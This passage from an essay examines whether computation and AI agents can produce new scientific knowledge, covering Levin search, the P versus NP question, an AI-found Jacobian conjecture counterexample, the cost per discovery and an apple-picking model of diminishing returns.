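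For a program of 200 bits, the length of 25 characters of ordinary text, the factor is 2^200, or about 10^60. A computer doing a billion billion steps every second since the Big Bang would have done about 4 × 10^35. Blind search is therefore feasible only for very short programs.

The search is faster if promising programs get more of the time, and a system can learn from experience which ones are promising. Achille and Soatto credit Ray Solomonoff with observing that someone who has solved related problems can describe a new solution in fewer bits by reusing parts of the old ones. They prove that the logarithm of the greatest possible speed-up equals the amount of information that the training data and the solution share, so each shared bit can halve the search time. If training supplies 187 of the 200 bits, 13 remain, which leaves 2^13, or about 8,000, possibilities to search.

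In practice, whether computation yields new knowledge depends on how often a trained model proposes the right idea. Suppose, for illustration, that it does so once in 10,000 tries. A human colleague who was right that rarely would be useless, but if a verifier can reject the model's failures, 10,000 independent tries have a 63% chance of including a success, and 46,000 have a 99% chance. At one success in 10^30 tries, no feasible amount of computing would be enough. If a solution needs three separate ideas, each with a chance of one in 10,000, the model needs about 30,000 tries if the verifier can confirm each idea as it comes. It needs about 10^12 if the verifier can test only the finished solution.

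Achille and Soatto acknowledge that most real problems have no known verifier. They also warn that a model with unlimited compute could solve every checkable problem by brute force, like a savant, without learning any strategy it could use elsewhere. Levin's search can thus produce discoveries without insight. But real systems have limited time, and Achille and Soatto show that a system can get faster only by learning something relevant to the solution from past data.

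### Finding and checking

Computer scientists do not know whether finding an answer must ever be much harder than checking one, a problem known as the P versus NP question. P is the class of problems a computer can solve in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's length, such as its square or cube. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check that quickly. If P and NP are the same class, then every problem whose solutions can be checked that quickly can also be solved that quickly. Most computer scientists believe that the classes differ, but Levin noted that nobody had proved even that finding a mathematical proof takes longer than verifying one. In January 2026 the physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram wrote in *P vs. NP and the Difficulty of Computation* that there had been almost no progress on the question in half a century.

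In March 1956, before the question had a name, Kurt Gödel wrote to John von Neumann to ask how quickly a machine could decide whether a formula has a proof of length n. Trying every possible proof takes a number of steps that grows exponentially with n. If a machine needed only a number of steps proportional to n, or even to n², Gödel thought it could replace mathematicians' thinking about yes-or-no questions, except for the choice of axioms. Mathematicians would only need to choose n so large that, if the machine found no proof, there would be no point in thinking further about the problem.

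A proof that P and NP differ would not establish how far AI can go in mathematics. It would show that no method is fast on every problem in NP, but mathematicians want answers to particular problems, many of which have structure that makes them easier than the worst case. A proof that P equals NP might not help either, since the fast method could take n^100 steps.

### A counterexample that anyone can check

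The Jacobian counterexample shows how much harder a result can be to find than to check in practice. The Jacobian conjecture is about polynomial maps, which use polynomials to calculate a new point's coordinates from those of an old one. The rates at which the new coordinates change with the old ones give the map's Jacobian determinant, whose size shows how much the map stretches or shrinks small volumes near each point. Where the determinant isn't zero, the map is reversible in a small enough neighbourhood. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, a second polynomial map undoes the first one completely. For example, the map from (x, y) to (x, y + x²) has determinant 1 everywhere, and subtracting x² from the second coordinate undoes it.

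No map can undo one that sends two different points to the same place. A counterexample therefore needs a constant, nonzero determinant and two points with the same result. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, note that Alpöge's announcement credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question. The map that he and Claude Fable produced turns (x, y, z) into (u, v, w):

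u = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

v = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

w = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

Start with the point (0, 0, −1/4). Because x and y are zero, u is simply z, and the result is (−1/4, 0, 0). Now take (1, −3/2, 13/2). Here xy = −3/2, so 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy both equal −1/2. Substituting gives:

u = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4

v = −12/8 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0

w = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0

Both points map to the same point, and so does a third, (−1, 3/2, 13/2). Computing the determinant takes more algebra, but it equals −2 everywhere. The problem dates from 1939. Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*, reports that people had verified the counterexample by the morning after its announcement. Ramos and colleagues also checked it in Isabelle, a proof checker similar to Lean.

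In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on his blog What's new, the mathematician Terence Tao thought brute force was highly unlikely to find such a map. The map's first formula has degree seven, and the determinant of such a map could have degree 18. For the determinant to be constant, about 1,300 of its coefficients must equal zero, while a polynomial of degree seven in three variables has only 120 coefficients to adjust.

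A rough calculation in the spirit of Levin's search supports the same conclusion. Written compactly, the three formulas take about 70 symbols. If each symbol is one of 16, the formulas take 280 bits, which allows about 10^84 possible strings. Other counterexamples or shorter descriptions would reduce that number, but it would have to fall enormously before blind search became possible.

Tao's post also shows how much the right idea narrows the search. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic. A typical cubic is a product of three linear factors, and any of them can serve as the linear polynomial, so three different pairs give the same cubic. But a small change to the cubic moves its roots only slightly, so if the linear and quadratic polynomials share no root, one can still tell which root belongs to which polynomial. After a suitable normalisation, multiplication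 can therefore be reversed locally but not globally, as a counterexample requires.

The normalised pairs form a four-dimensional space, and the conjecture concerns ordinary coordinate space, so Tao restricts the map to a three-dimensional slice. It must be possible to label the pairs in this slice with three ordinary coordinates using only polynomials. Up to symmetry there are only three kinds of slice, and one of them works. Someone who already had the idea of multiplying polynomials would have three cases to try. Mathematicians found this explanation after the counterexample, so it isn't evidence of how Fable found the map. Tao still has no fully satisfying geometric reason why that slice works. The conjecture remains open in two dimensions.

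The counterexample shows that computation can yield new knowledge in mathematics without any new observation of the world. The conjecture was already false in three dimensions in 1939, and the polynomials that refute it use only addition and multiplication.

### What irreducibility rules out

Wolfram gives a different argument for a limit in *Can AI Solve Science?* (March 2024). He argues that many systems are computationally irreducible, meaning that there is no general shortcut to finding out what they will do. One has to work through the steps or do an equivalent amount of computation. He also holds that no brain or AI system can perform computations fundamentally more sophisticated than those of the systems it studies. AI therefore can't predict every system without doing this work, so it can't "solve" science. He thinks science is possible because even irreducible systems have "pockets"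 of reducibility, where some aspect of their behaviour does have a shortcut. For example, astronomers can predict an eclipse without simulating every day until it happens.

In his study of P versus NP, Wolfram settled some small cases completely by going through all 4,096 Turing machines (idealised computers) with two states and two symbols. He proved that for eight of the functions they compute, even the fastest of these machines needs about 2n² steps for some inputs of n digits, though a larger machine might be faster. He also found a machine that takes exponentially many steps to return its input unchanged, which another machine does in one step. A long computation can therefore have a very short equivalent, and nobody has a general way to recognise when it does.

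If Wolfram is right, neither AI systems nor human scientists can predict everything faster than it happens, and science will never be finished. But his argument is about shortcuts, so it doesn't settle how much a system can discover by doing the computation in full. If a question is irreducible, more compute is what it takes to answer it.

Some of Wolfram's own discoveries came from computation with very little guidance. In 1981 he enumerated the simplest cellular automata, expecting simple behaviour, and found that rule 30 behaves in complex ways. He later used systematic enumeration to find a Turing machine with two states and three symbols, which a 2007 proof showed to be universal, meaning it can carry out any computation. There are only about three million machines of that size, so describing one takes about 22 bits, which is short enough for blind search to find it.

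Wolfram's 2024 essay went beyond his general argument by predicting that irreducibility would make it hard for AI to help much at the frontiers of mathematics. The later results on unit distances, the Jacobian conjecture and the Navier–Stokes equations run counter to that prediction. These problems had manageable solutions, and irreducibility gives no way to tell in advance which open problems don't. His experiments also tested a narrower system than today's agents. He trained a network with about 800,000 parameters on 32 million examples of a cellular automaton, and it predicted the simple parts but usually failed on the complicated ones. An agent can write a program that runs the automaton step by step, and Wolfram recommended combining AI with explicit computation.

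By September 2026 Wolfram was calling AI unquestionably useful in *What's the Future for Pure Math Research in the Age of AI?* He wrote that it can easily try many combinations of results from millions of papers, but that great mathematics depends above all on its questions, which come from human imagination. In 2024 he had argued that no abstract standard determines what is interesting for a machine to discover, because people make things interesting through the directions they choose. Even if people decide what is interesting, a machine could still propose questions that they come to care about.

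An example in the 2024 essay counts against the view that only human choices make a theorem interesting. Wolfram listed the theorems of basic logic in order, starting with the simplest, and picked out those that did not follow from earlier ones. This mechanical rule selected almost exactly the theorems that textbooks name. Wolfram calls basic logic a rather constrained case, and the rule might fail in fields where people value a theorem for its uses elsewhere.

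## How much effort a discovery takes

Even if computation can produce new knowledge in principle, nobody benefits if the search costs too much. Many people expect it to, because important discoveries have taken gifted people years of work. They take those years as a measure of how hard the discoveries were, and conclude that a machine, which can't avoid that difficulty, can't produce an important discovery in an afternoon for a few hundred dollars.

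Discoveries have often taken people years of work. Andrew Wiles worked on Fermat's Last Theorem for seven years before he announced a proof in 1993, and then needed over a year more to repair a gap in it. But the time a discovery took is not a reliable measure of its difficulty. Researchers spend those years learning the field, trying routes that fail, recognising the right idea and checking it. If a machine does some of these with very little computation and others no better than people do, the total time a person needed is a poor guide to what the machine will need.

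Each person who wants to reach the edge of a field has to learn it from the beginning, but a language model learns during training and all its later users benefit. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 50 unpublished calculations from theoretical physics, with and without web search. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 right with search and 46 without it, although many of the problems depend on formulas from specialist papers. For one problem, a human would have had to look up a particular paper just to understand the notation. The researchers infer that the models have memorised large parts of the physics literature.

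A person can lose months on an approach that fails, and often the will to continue. AI agents can try several approaches at once and abandon the failures within hours, though this still uses compute. Like people, agents sometimes dismiss good ideas too early. In one project in Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), an agent dismissed the key idea as infeasible, and the project succeeded because a second agent working on the same idea found a way to use it.

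Years of training can make the right idea harder to recognise. In *Michael Nielsen – How science actually progresses* (2026), an interview with Patel, the physicist Michael Nielsen guesses that this happened to Poincaré, who had the main principles of special relativity but kept looking for a force that squeezes moving objects. In such cases, part of the effort comes from the discoverer's habits, and someone without those habits would not need to make it.

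### Discoveries that were cheaper than they looked

Don Swanson, whose fish oil hypothesis of 1986 came up earlier, was an information scientist with no medical training. Papers on Raynaud's syndrome reported that patients' blood was often unusually thick, their platelets clumped together, and their small vessels tightened too readily. Papers on fish oil reported that it thinned the blood, reduced clumping and relaxed the vessels. Swanson only had to read both sets and notice that they described opposite effects. Three years later, a small controlled trial found that fish oil helped patients tolerate cold if they had the primary form of the syndrome, but not if another disease had caused it.

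Swanson called such links "undiscovered public knowledge". His step took little effort only because many laboratories had already done the hard work of establishing the separate facts. A language model can use that work too, so it doesn't add to the effort of finding the next link.

The record of simultaneous discovery also suggests that many discoveries don't need one exceptional person. *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), by the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas, lists 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people made independently. Robert Merton's *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961) describes a set of 264, of which 179 had two discoverers, 51 had three and 17 had four. The best-known pair is Darwin and Wallace, who both arrived at natural selection. Nielsen argues that ideas like theirs had to wait for other discoveries, in this case that the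 Earth is extremely old. The centuries before Darwin therefore don't show how hard natural selection was to think of once people knew the Earth's age.

Merton still thought talent mattered. He described a genius as someone who does the work of many lesser scientists, and Lord Kelvin took part in at least 32 of these multiple discoveries. Nearly all the co-discoverers were also experts, so while the lists are evidence that a discovery doesn't need a unique mind, they don't show that it needs no training.

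In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), the historian Derek de Solla Price inferred from Merton's numbers that researchers may miss a large share of the ideas within their reach. Suppose 1,000 blindfolded people each reach for one of 1,000 apples at random. On average, two people will reach for the same apple in 184 cases and three will in 61, which is close to Merton's 179 and 51. The same calculation leaves 368 apples untouched, which correspond to missed ideas if discovery works at all like this. The fit is weak evidence, because real ideas are not equally easy to reach and nobody can count the missed ones. But it gives a reason to expect that experts have overlooked some discoveries that would take little effort.

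Liam Price, a 23-year-old with no advanced mathematical training, seems to have solved an open problem known as Erdős #1196 in April 2026 by giving it to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro. He did not know the problem's history. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* reports that he used a single prompt. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solves a longstanding open Erdős math problem*, the model took about 80 minutes to find a proof and another 30 to write it up.

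The problem concerns primitive sets, sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another. The primes are one example. The score of such a set is the sum of 1/(n log n) over every number n in it. In 1966 Erdős and two colleagues conjectured that when all the numbers in a primitive set are large, the score can't be much above 1. The best upper bound anyone had proved was about 1.399.

Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues (2026) explain the method they developed from the model's output in *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains*. The method starts with a number and repeatedly divides it by a randomly chosen prime or power of a prime, with probabilities that depend on logarithms. From 12, the chain goes to 6 with probability log 2/log 12, or 28%, to 3 with the same probability, and to 4 with probability log 3/log 12, or 44%. These add up to 1 because log 2 + log 2 + log 3 = log 12. Every number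 in the chain divides all the earlier ones, so a primitive set can contain at most one of them. The probabilities that the chain reaches each member of the set therefore add up to at most 1.

The chain can also run in reverse, starting at 1 and multiplying at each step. It then reaches each large number n with a probability close to 1/(n log n), which is the amount n adds to the score. The score of a set of large numbers therefore can't be much above 1.

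Each step is fairly simple, and mathematicians already knew the identity about logarithms from related problems. Yet Alexeev and colleagues found no sign that anyone had used the method on primitive sets since Erdős's 1935 paper. The problem stayed open for decades partly because mathematicians kept starting the same way. Nature reports that earlier attempts began by restating the problem in the language of probability, while the model kept to Erdős's own terms. Terence Tao told Scientific American that the people who had tried it "collectively made a slight wrong turn at move one", and that the problem may have been easier than expected.

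The two hours don't include all the work. Jared Duker Lichtman, who had tried to prove the conjecture himself, said the model's raw proof was quite poor and that an expert had to work out what it meant. The method then gave results on several other problems, including a second 1966 conjecture that the same model also proved in an autonomous run. Price had another success too. METR records that he and GPT-5.4 Pro later settled Erdős #1202, which was also on mathematician Ben Green's list of 100 open problems. Mathematicians had been resolving just under two problems a year from that list.

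### Why human research keeps needing more effort

On the other side, economists have good evidence that progress takes more research effort than it used to. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb divided the rate of progress in a field by the number of researchers producing it. The number of transistors on a computer chip has long doubled about every two years, but keeping up that pace has come to require more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Across the whole American economy, research effort grew 23-fold from the 1930s, while productivity growth slowed. Progress per researcher fell by a factor of 41, halving about every 13 years.

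The economists measured progress in percentages, so going from a million transistors to two million counts the same as going from a thousand to two thousand. A research group that improved by the same absolute amount every year would appear to be getting worse. The 41-fold fall therefore doesn't mean that one discovery now takes 41 times the work.

Other records show effort rising without that complication. Computer scientists use an exponent to describe how quickly the work of multiplying two large tables of numbers grows as the tables get larger. By METR's count, mathematicians lowered the best proved exponent from 2.8074 in 1969 to 2.3755 in 1990, but the six improvements after 2010 lowered it by only 0.0024.

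The economist Benjamin Jones (not the co-author above) proposed one cause in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009). As knowledge accumulates, each generation has more to learn before it can add anything. People can study for longer, or specialise more narrowly and then need larger teams. Jones found that American inventors' age at first invention was rising by about 0.6 years per decade, and the size of their teams by about 17%.

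A rough calculation suggests that the burden of knowledge explains only part of the rise in effort per discovery. Losing 0.6 years from a 35-year career and adding 17% to every team raises the effort per invention by about 19% per decade, but progress per researcher that halves every 13 years means a rise of about 70% per decade. Narrow specialists may also miss connections like Swanson's, which would add to the burden but isn't included in either of Jones's figures. Even so, much of the rise probably has other causes. Language models would relieve much of the burden because they learn only once, in training, but if the remaining ideas are simply harder to find, agents will meet diminishing returns too.

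Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery*, suggest one of those other causes. Earlier inventors could use theories from physics to decide where to look. Much of today's frontier is in biology, where there are too many possible molecules to test and no comparable theory for predicting which will work. The effort then goes into failed tests, and a model that predicts success better would reduce that effort.

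### What recent results cost

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method that lets a computer check who sent a message. Its designers built it to resist quantum computers, and NIST, the American standards agency, was considering adopting it. Breaking it requires solving a hard problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Earlier researchers had proved that a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice would allow a faster attack, but nobody knew whether HAWK's lattice had one that an attacker could find.

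Anthropic's Mythos Preview model found an attack on the cryptographic scheme HAWK. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack reduces the expected number of operations needed to recover a secret key from about 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of 67 million. Larger keys remain impractical to attack, but HAWK would need keys twice as long to be as secure as its designers had thought, which removes much of its appeal. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the designers confirmed the attack and withdrew HAWK on 29 July, the day after Anthropic published it.

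Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years. Anthropic reports that finding, developing and verifying the attack took about 60 hours and roughly $100,000 of computing at its customer prices. The researcher in charge was not a lattice specialist and mostly gave advice on managing the project. The discovery was fast but not especially cheap, since that is about what it costs to employ a junior researcher for a year.

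The company spent about the same on attacking AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data. AES scrambles a message in ten rounds, and cryptographers study versions with fewer rounds to estimate its strength. At first the model reported that it had found nothing "because there's nothing easy to find" in the world's most-studied cipher of its kind. After a few messages urging it to look for something new, it found an attack on seven rounds that is 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier one, but still far too slow to use.

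Mythos took a week to develop the AES attack and wrote about a billion tokens. Two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. They and their colleagues spent several hundred hours learning enough cryptography to check it and preparing the paper. Assuming 300 hours at $150 an hour, their time adds $45,000 to the $100,000. A specialist might have been quicker. The HAWK attack was much easier to verify, because researchers could run it on a computer and see whether it recovered the key.

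The price of an AI discovery varies widely. The HAWK attack cost about 40,000 times as much as one of the answers to the physics problems of Chandra and colleagues. A typical calculation in that set would take a world expert about a day or less without AI, and an expert in a neighbouring specialty considerably longer. GPT-6 Astra's 50 attempts cost $116.28 in total, or $2.33 each. But the researchers had asked contributors to publish any important results directly, so the problems are what they call "turn-the-crank" research, which uses known techniques to extend a known result. The answers were new, and a few might have made a minor paper.

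### The cost of one success

An agent that usually fails can still be worth running, depending on what each failure costs. If every attempt has the same chance of success and someone has to check every answer, the average cost is:

cost per success = (cost of an attempt + cost of a check) / success rate

In an invented example, each attempt costs $500, each check costs $200, and 1% of attempts succeed. One success then costs an average of $700/0.01, or $70,000. Halving the price of an attempt lowers this to $45,000, while doubling the success rate lowers it to $35,000. If each check instead took $5,000 of an expert's time, a success would cost $550,000, and 90% of that would be spent on checking wrong answers.

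Even if a success takes 100 attempts on average, there is a 37% chance that the first 100 all fail. A laboratory that wanted a 95% chance of at least one success would have to budget for 299 attempts, or about $209,000.

Under a rule given by Agrawal and colleagues, a laboratory ranks candidates by their predicted chance of success, tests them in order, and stops when the next test costs more than its chance of success multiplied by the value of succeeding. In the invented case, a $700 test with a 1% chance of success is justified only if the discovery is worth at least $70,000. A better predictive model moves good candidates up the list, so the laboratory pays for fewer failed tests before it reaches a good candidate.

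The physics results show how much checking can add to the cost of a right answer. The table gives each agent's total cost, with web search, divided by its number of right answers. The last column adds an assumed $100 for an expert to check each of the 50 answers.

| Agent | Right answers out of 50 | Total cost | Cost per right answer | With $100 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | $116.28 | $2.37 | $104 |
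| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | $240.43 | $5.23 | $114 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | $95.01 | $2.79 | $150 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | $37.42 | $1.39 | $187 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | $311.71 | $14.84 | $253 |

GLM's figure uses list prices because the researchers paid a flat fee. If checking is free, DeepSeek is the cheapest per right answer. Once a check costs more than about $1.20, GPT-6 Astra is cheaper because it produces fewer wrong answers to check. For anyone who has to pay a person to read the output, the more reliable model is therefore usually the better buy, even at several times the price per attempt.

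The formula can mislead when attempts are not independent. No agent solved one of the problems, which asked for an equation that would produce a given curve. If a model lacks an idea that the solution needs, its thousandth attempt may be no more likely to succeed than its first, and the average over other problems does not show this. Checks can also fail. The researchers initially marked several more of Astra's answers wrong, then found that Astra had been right and the experts' solutions contained subtle errors.

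### What published prices leave out

Most published prices are for successful projects. Price told Scientific American that he occasionally gives Erdős problems to the model, and nobody has published a count of the failed attempts. If a company ran ten projects at $100,000 each and announced the one that worked, the true cost of the discovery would be $1 million. Anthropic reported improving known attacks on three other cryptographic algorithms by less than a factor of ten, but it gave no costs for these weaker results. The physics test is better evidence of cost because its price covers every attempt on a fixed list of problems.

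Sometimes the amount of computing behind a discovery is not disclosed. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. In the blog post *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026), Grey Enlightenment complains that Alpöge did not say how much compute he used. The proof runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean, in addition to a draft of more than 250,000 pages. The blogger had spent $1,300 and more than two weeks of computation on a much smaller mathematical result of his own, and he guesses that Alpöge used at least 1,000 times as much compute. At the blogger's prices that would cost $1.3 million or more, but the multiple is only a guess, and a company doesn't pay retail prices for its own chips.

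The cost of training is a large omission, though how much of it to count depends on the question. Someone deciding whether to run an existing model on one more problem can ignore it because the money is already spent, but an estimate of what AI discoveries cost society has to include it. The cost per use may still be small if the model is used enough. If a model cost $5 billion to train and people used it for a billion tasks, each task's share would be $5. If the company had built it only to make 50 important discoveries, each discovery's share would be $100 million. In practice, customers who want help with software and email pay for most of the training, and scientists can use the model at a small extra cost.

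Someone also has to choose the problem. Erdős and his colleagues had stated #1196 precisely, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom maintains the website where Price found it. For the physics test, more than thirty experts had to devise questions that were relevant to research and had answers that nobody could guess or look up. Chandra and colleagues point out that physicists normally reach a concrete calculation only after they have built a theory and decided what to calculate with it. The $2.37 covers that last stage. Old, famous problems make AI discovery look like less work than it will be where nobody has yet worked out the question, because people completed the earlier stages of those problems long ago.

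### How far intuitions missed

Recorded forecasts gave people a chance to test the argument from effort. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with what happened over 18 months. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve an open mathematical problem of the Millennium Prize class was about 2054. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof came in September 2026, about 28 years earlier than that forecast.

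Later forecasts were closer but still too slow. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025), which collected predictions from 339 experts, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium problem by 2040. That is about 6% a year if the chance is constant, but it happened within a year of the report. Todd, who was more optimistic about AI than most forecasters, had put the chance of a solution by the end of 2027 at 7%.

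He gives two reasons for his mistake. First, models mastered FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard problems with known answers, faster than he expected. He had forecast a score of 32% by the end of 2026, and models reached 94% by September. Second, he had expected a larger gap between solving such problems and having new insights. This second reason is close to the argument from effort, which is that discovery is a different kind of work from solving difficult exercises and takes much more effort.

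Forecasters got some things right. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed a survey of predictions for 2025 and found that the median forecast was mostly close. For FrontierMath, the median forecast was 40% and the actual score was 40.7%. Most forecasters, including Todd, also correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now. So people could extend a benchmark's trend by a year fairly well, and their worst errors were about when rising scores would lead to discoveries. Those errors concern what AI can do, not what it costs, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how much the Navier–Stokes proof cost.

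Todd adds that he had not appreciated how progress looks on a logarithmic scale, where a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. The formula for cost per success shows why such progress is easy to miss. If a model's chance of solving an open problem rises from one in a million to one in 10,000, then at the invented price of $700 for an attempt and a check, the cost of a success falls from $700 million to $7 million. But someone who makes 50 attempts will almost certainly see 50 failures both before and after. After another hundredfold improvement, the cost falls to $70,000, and 50 attempts have about a 39% chance of producing a discovery.

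## Whether discoveries keep coming or run out

The formula for the cost of one success assumes a constant success rate, but a model may solve the problems that suit it first and leave the harder ones. More compute will keep producing discoveries as long as the model solves a steady share of the problems people give it. If the model stalls after solving a few dozen, more compute produces a single burst of discoveries, and another burst requires a better model.

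By the spring of 2026, AI had helped to solve about fifty of Erdős's problems, and some six hundred were still open. Terence Tao saw this progress as coming in bursts. He compared the tools to machines in a mountain range that can jump two metres, higher than any person. They soon reach the top of all the low walls, and may clear a few more after the next big advance in the models.

### The apple-picking model

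*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) quotes Tao's remarks and turns the pattern into an equation. In the model, discoveries are apples at different heights on a tree. An agent is a robot that picks quickly but reaches only up to a height λ (lambda), while people pick slowly but can reach every apple. An apple counts as low if an agent can reach it, even if people would find that discovery hard.

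Suppose the apples are spread evenly from height 0 to height 1, so that λ is also the share within the agents' reach. Let x_A and x_H be the amounts spent on agents and on people, and let r_A and r_H be the rates at which that spending finds unpicked apples. The share of apples remaining is:

λ e^(−r_A x_A − r_H x_H) + (1 − λ) e^(−r_H x_H)

The first term covers the low apples, which both agents and people pick, and the second covers the high apples, which only people pick. The exponentials represent diminishing returns, because each unit of spending removes the same fraction of the apples still within reach.

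Take λ = 0.6, an agent rate of 5 and a human rate of 1. At the start, money spent on agents picks apples three times as fast as money spent on people (0.6 × 5 against 1), so a laboratory should begin with agents. By the time it has spent 0.36 on them, the low apples have fallen from 60% of the tree to 10%, and half of all the apples remain. Agents now pick at a rate of 0.1 × 5, or 0.5, and people at 0.5 × 1, which is the same. From here on, the laboratory should spend its money on people. The general formula for this switching point is:

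x_A = (1/r_A) × ln[λ(r_A − r_H) / ((1 − λ) r_H)]

If the laboratory spent another 0.36 on agents after the switching point, it would pick only another 8% of the tree's apples. Agents alone would always leave at least 40%, however much the laboratory spent on them. People starting on an identical tree would leave 70% after a spend of 0.36, but they would overtake the agents at about 0.9. Once people take over, they pick the low and high apples in equal proportion, so agents don't become the better buy again until a new model arrives.

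The table shows what changes if a better model raises λ to 0.8 while the two rates stay the same.

| | λ = 0.6 | λ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Spend on agents before money passes to people | 0.36 | 0.55 |
| Apples left at that point | 50% | 25% |
| Apples left if people alone had spent as much | 70% | 57% |
| Least that agents alone can ever leave | 40% | 20% |
| Spend at which people alone overtake agents alone | 0.9 | 1.6 |

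Cheaper compute helps much less than a better AI model. If agents with λ = 0.6 became ten times cheaper to run, their rate would rise from 5 to 50. The laboratory would switch to people after spending only 0.09, with 41% of the apples still left. In this model, more inference compute brings the burst sooner but hardly makes it larger.

Now suppose the better model arrives just after the first one reaches its switching point, with half the apples left. Spending another 0.36 on the new agents reduces the apples left to 25% of the original number, while people would have needed 0.69. Each generation of agents leaves fewer apples, but when people take over again, they remove the same proportion of the remaining apples per unit of spending as before.

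The starting point also matters. If people have already spent 1 on the tree, they have left 37% of the apples, and agents with λ = 0.6 can reduce that to 15%. So agents can beat the best human result without being able to replace the people who produced it. Cunningham and Shetty estimate, on what they call a very loose reading of the evidence, that agents in March 2026 could advance a well-studied optimisation problem by the equivalent of about a week of professional work. In another passage they put it at about a month. Running the agent twice would not double that progress.

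Cunningham and Shetty's model leaves out that agents also help people pick faster, and that many fields need experiments as well as thought. It also keeps the tree fixed, so no discovery makes another easier or raises a new question, though real discoveries do both. For example, the method from GPT-5.4 Pro's proof about primitive sets later gave results on several other problems. For this reason, and because companies release new models so often, they expect overall progress to look smoother than a series of steps.

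### Speeding up small language models

Cunningham and Shetty's main evidence comes from research on AI itself. In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy ran a project called autoresearch, in which an agent edited the program that trains a small language model. After each edit, the agent trained the model for about five minutes on one GPU and checked how well it predicted text. In about two days the agent tried around 700 changes and kept about 20. Together, the changes it kept cut the time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, by about 11%.

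One useful change therefore took about 35 attempts, or three hours on a single GPU. The agent found changes that Karpathy had missed when he tuned the program by hand, but it mostly adjusted numerical settings. Some of its edits only changed the random seed, an arbitrary number that sets the starting conditions of a training run. Karpathy did not consider the work ground-breaking research yet, and found agents "cagey" about open-ended ideas.

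The nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a language model to a fixed standard in the shortest time, allows a comparison between AI and human contributions. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes. One of the largest human ideas was Muon, a new way of adjusting a model's parameters during training, which reduced the time by 21%. Developers have since used it for models thousands of times larger. Contestants credited AI systems with helping on four improvements. One replaced slow loops with a faster library function and saved about 1.2%, and another merged two operations on the GPU and saved about 0.9%. Matching the contest's total progress would take about 350 improvements of 1% each.

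Some gains by AI systems have been larger. AlphaEvolve sped up an important piece of Gemini's training software by 23%. TTT-Discover beat the best human version of a GPU program used in AlphaFold by more than 15%. The engineers who set that task said its strategy was like the best humans', "but executed better". A large gain can also reflect a poor starting point. On one benchmark, an agent made a program 142 times faster by replacing ordinary Python code with calls to a standard mathematical library, which any specialist would have thought of.

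### Discovery rates in three fields

These examples come from a few projects, and people tend to publicise successes. In August 2026, METR looked instead for changes in the overall rate of public discoveries, taking January 2026 as the point when an effect of AI might appear. The rise was clearest in software vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker could exploit. The table shows how many were disclosed in cURL and OpenSSL, two widely used pieces of internet software, in the Firefox browser and in Microsoft's products. The fourth column scales the 2026 count up to a full year.

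| Software | Flaws in 2025 | Flaws in 2026 | Yearly pace compared with 2025 | 2026 flaws credited to AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8 times | 15 |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 11 times | 18 |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8 times | 37 |
| Microsoft | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5 times | 26 |

Many of the extra flaws are minor. The cURL project rated 12 of its 15 AI-credited flaws as low in severity, compared with 10 of the other 21. From the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, the number of flaws that attackers are known to have used rose by 10%, according to the security firm VulnCheck, while the number of all reported flaws rose by 45%. But attackers often take months or years to use a flaw, so the gap may narrow.

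METR found that progress in mathematics had probably accelerated, but that the acceleration was hard to measure. Combinatorics papers on the main preprint server rose from 377 in January to 743 in July, but more papers don't necessarily mean more discoveries. Between December 2025 and August 2026, people and AI systems settled two problems on Ben Green's list and half of another. The earlier rate was just under two a year, and at that rate three in that time would happen by chance about one time in nine, even if the half counts as a whole. The record for Erdős's problems shows a clearer rise, but its dates are unreliable, and it also rises in 2024, before AI was solving many of them.

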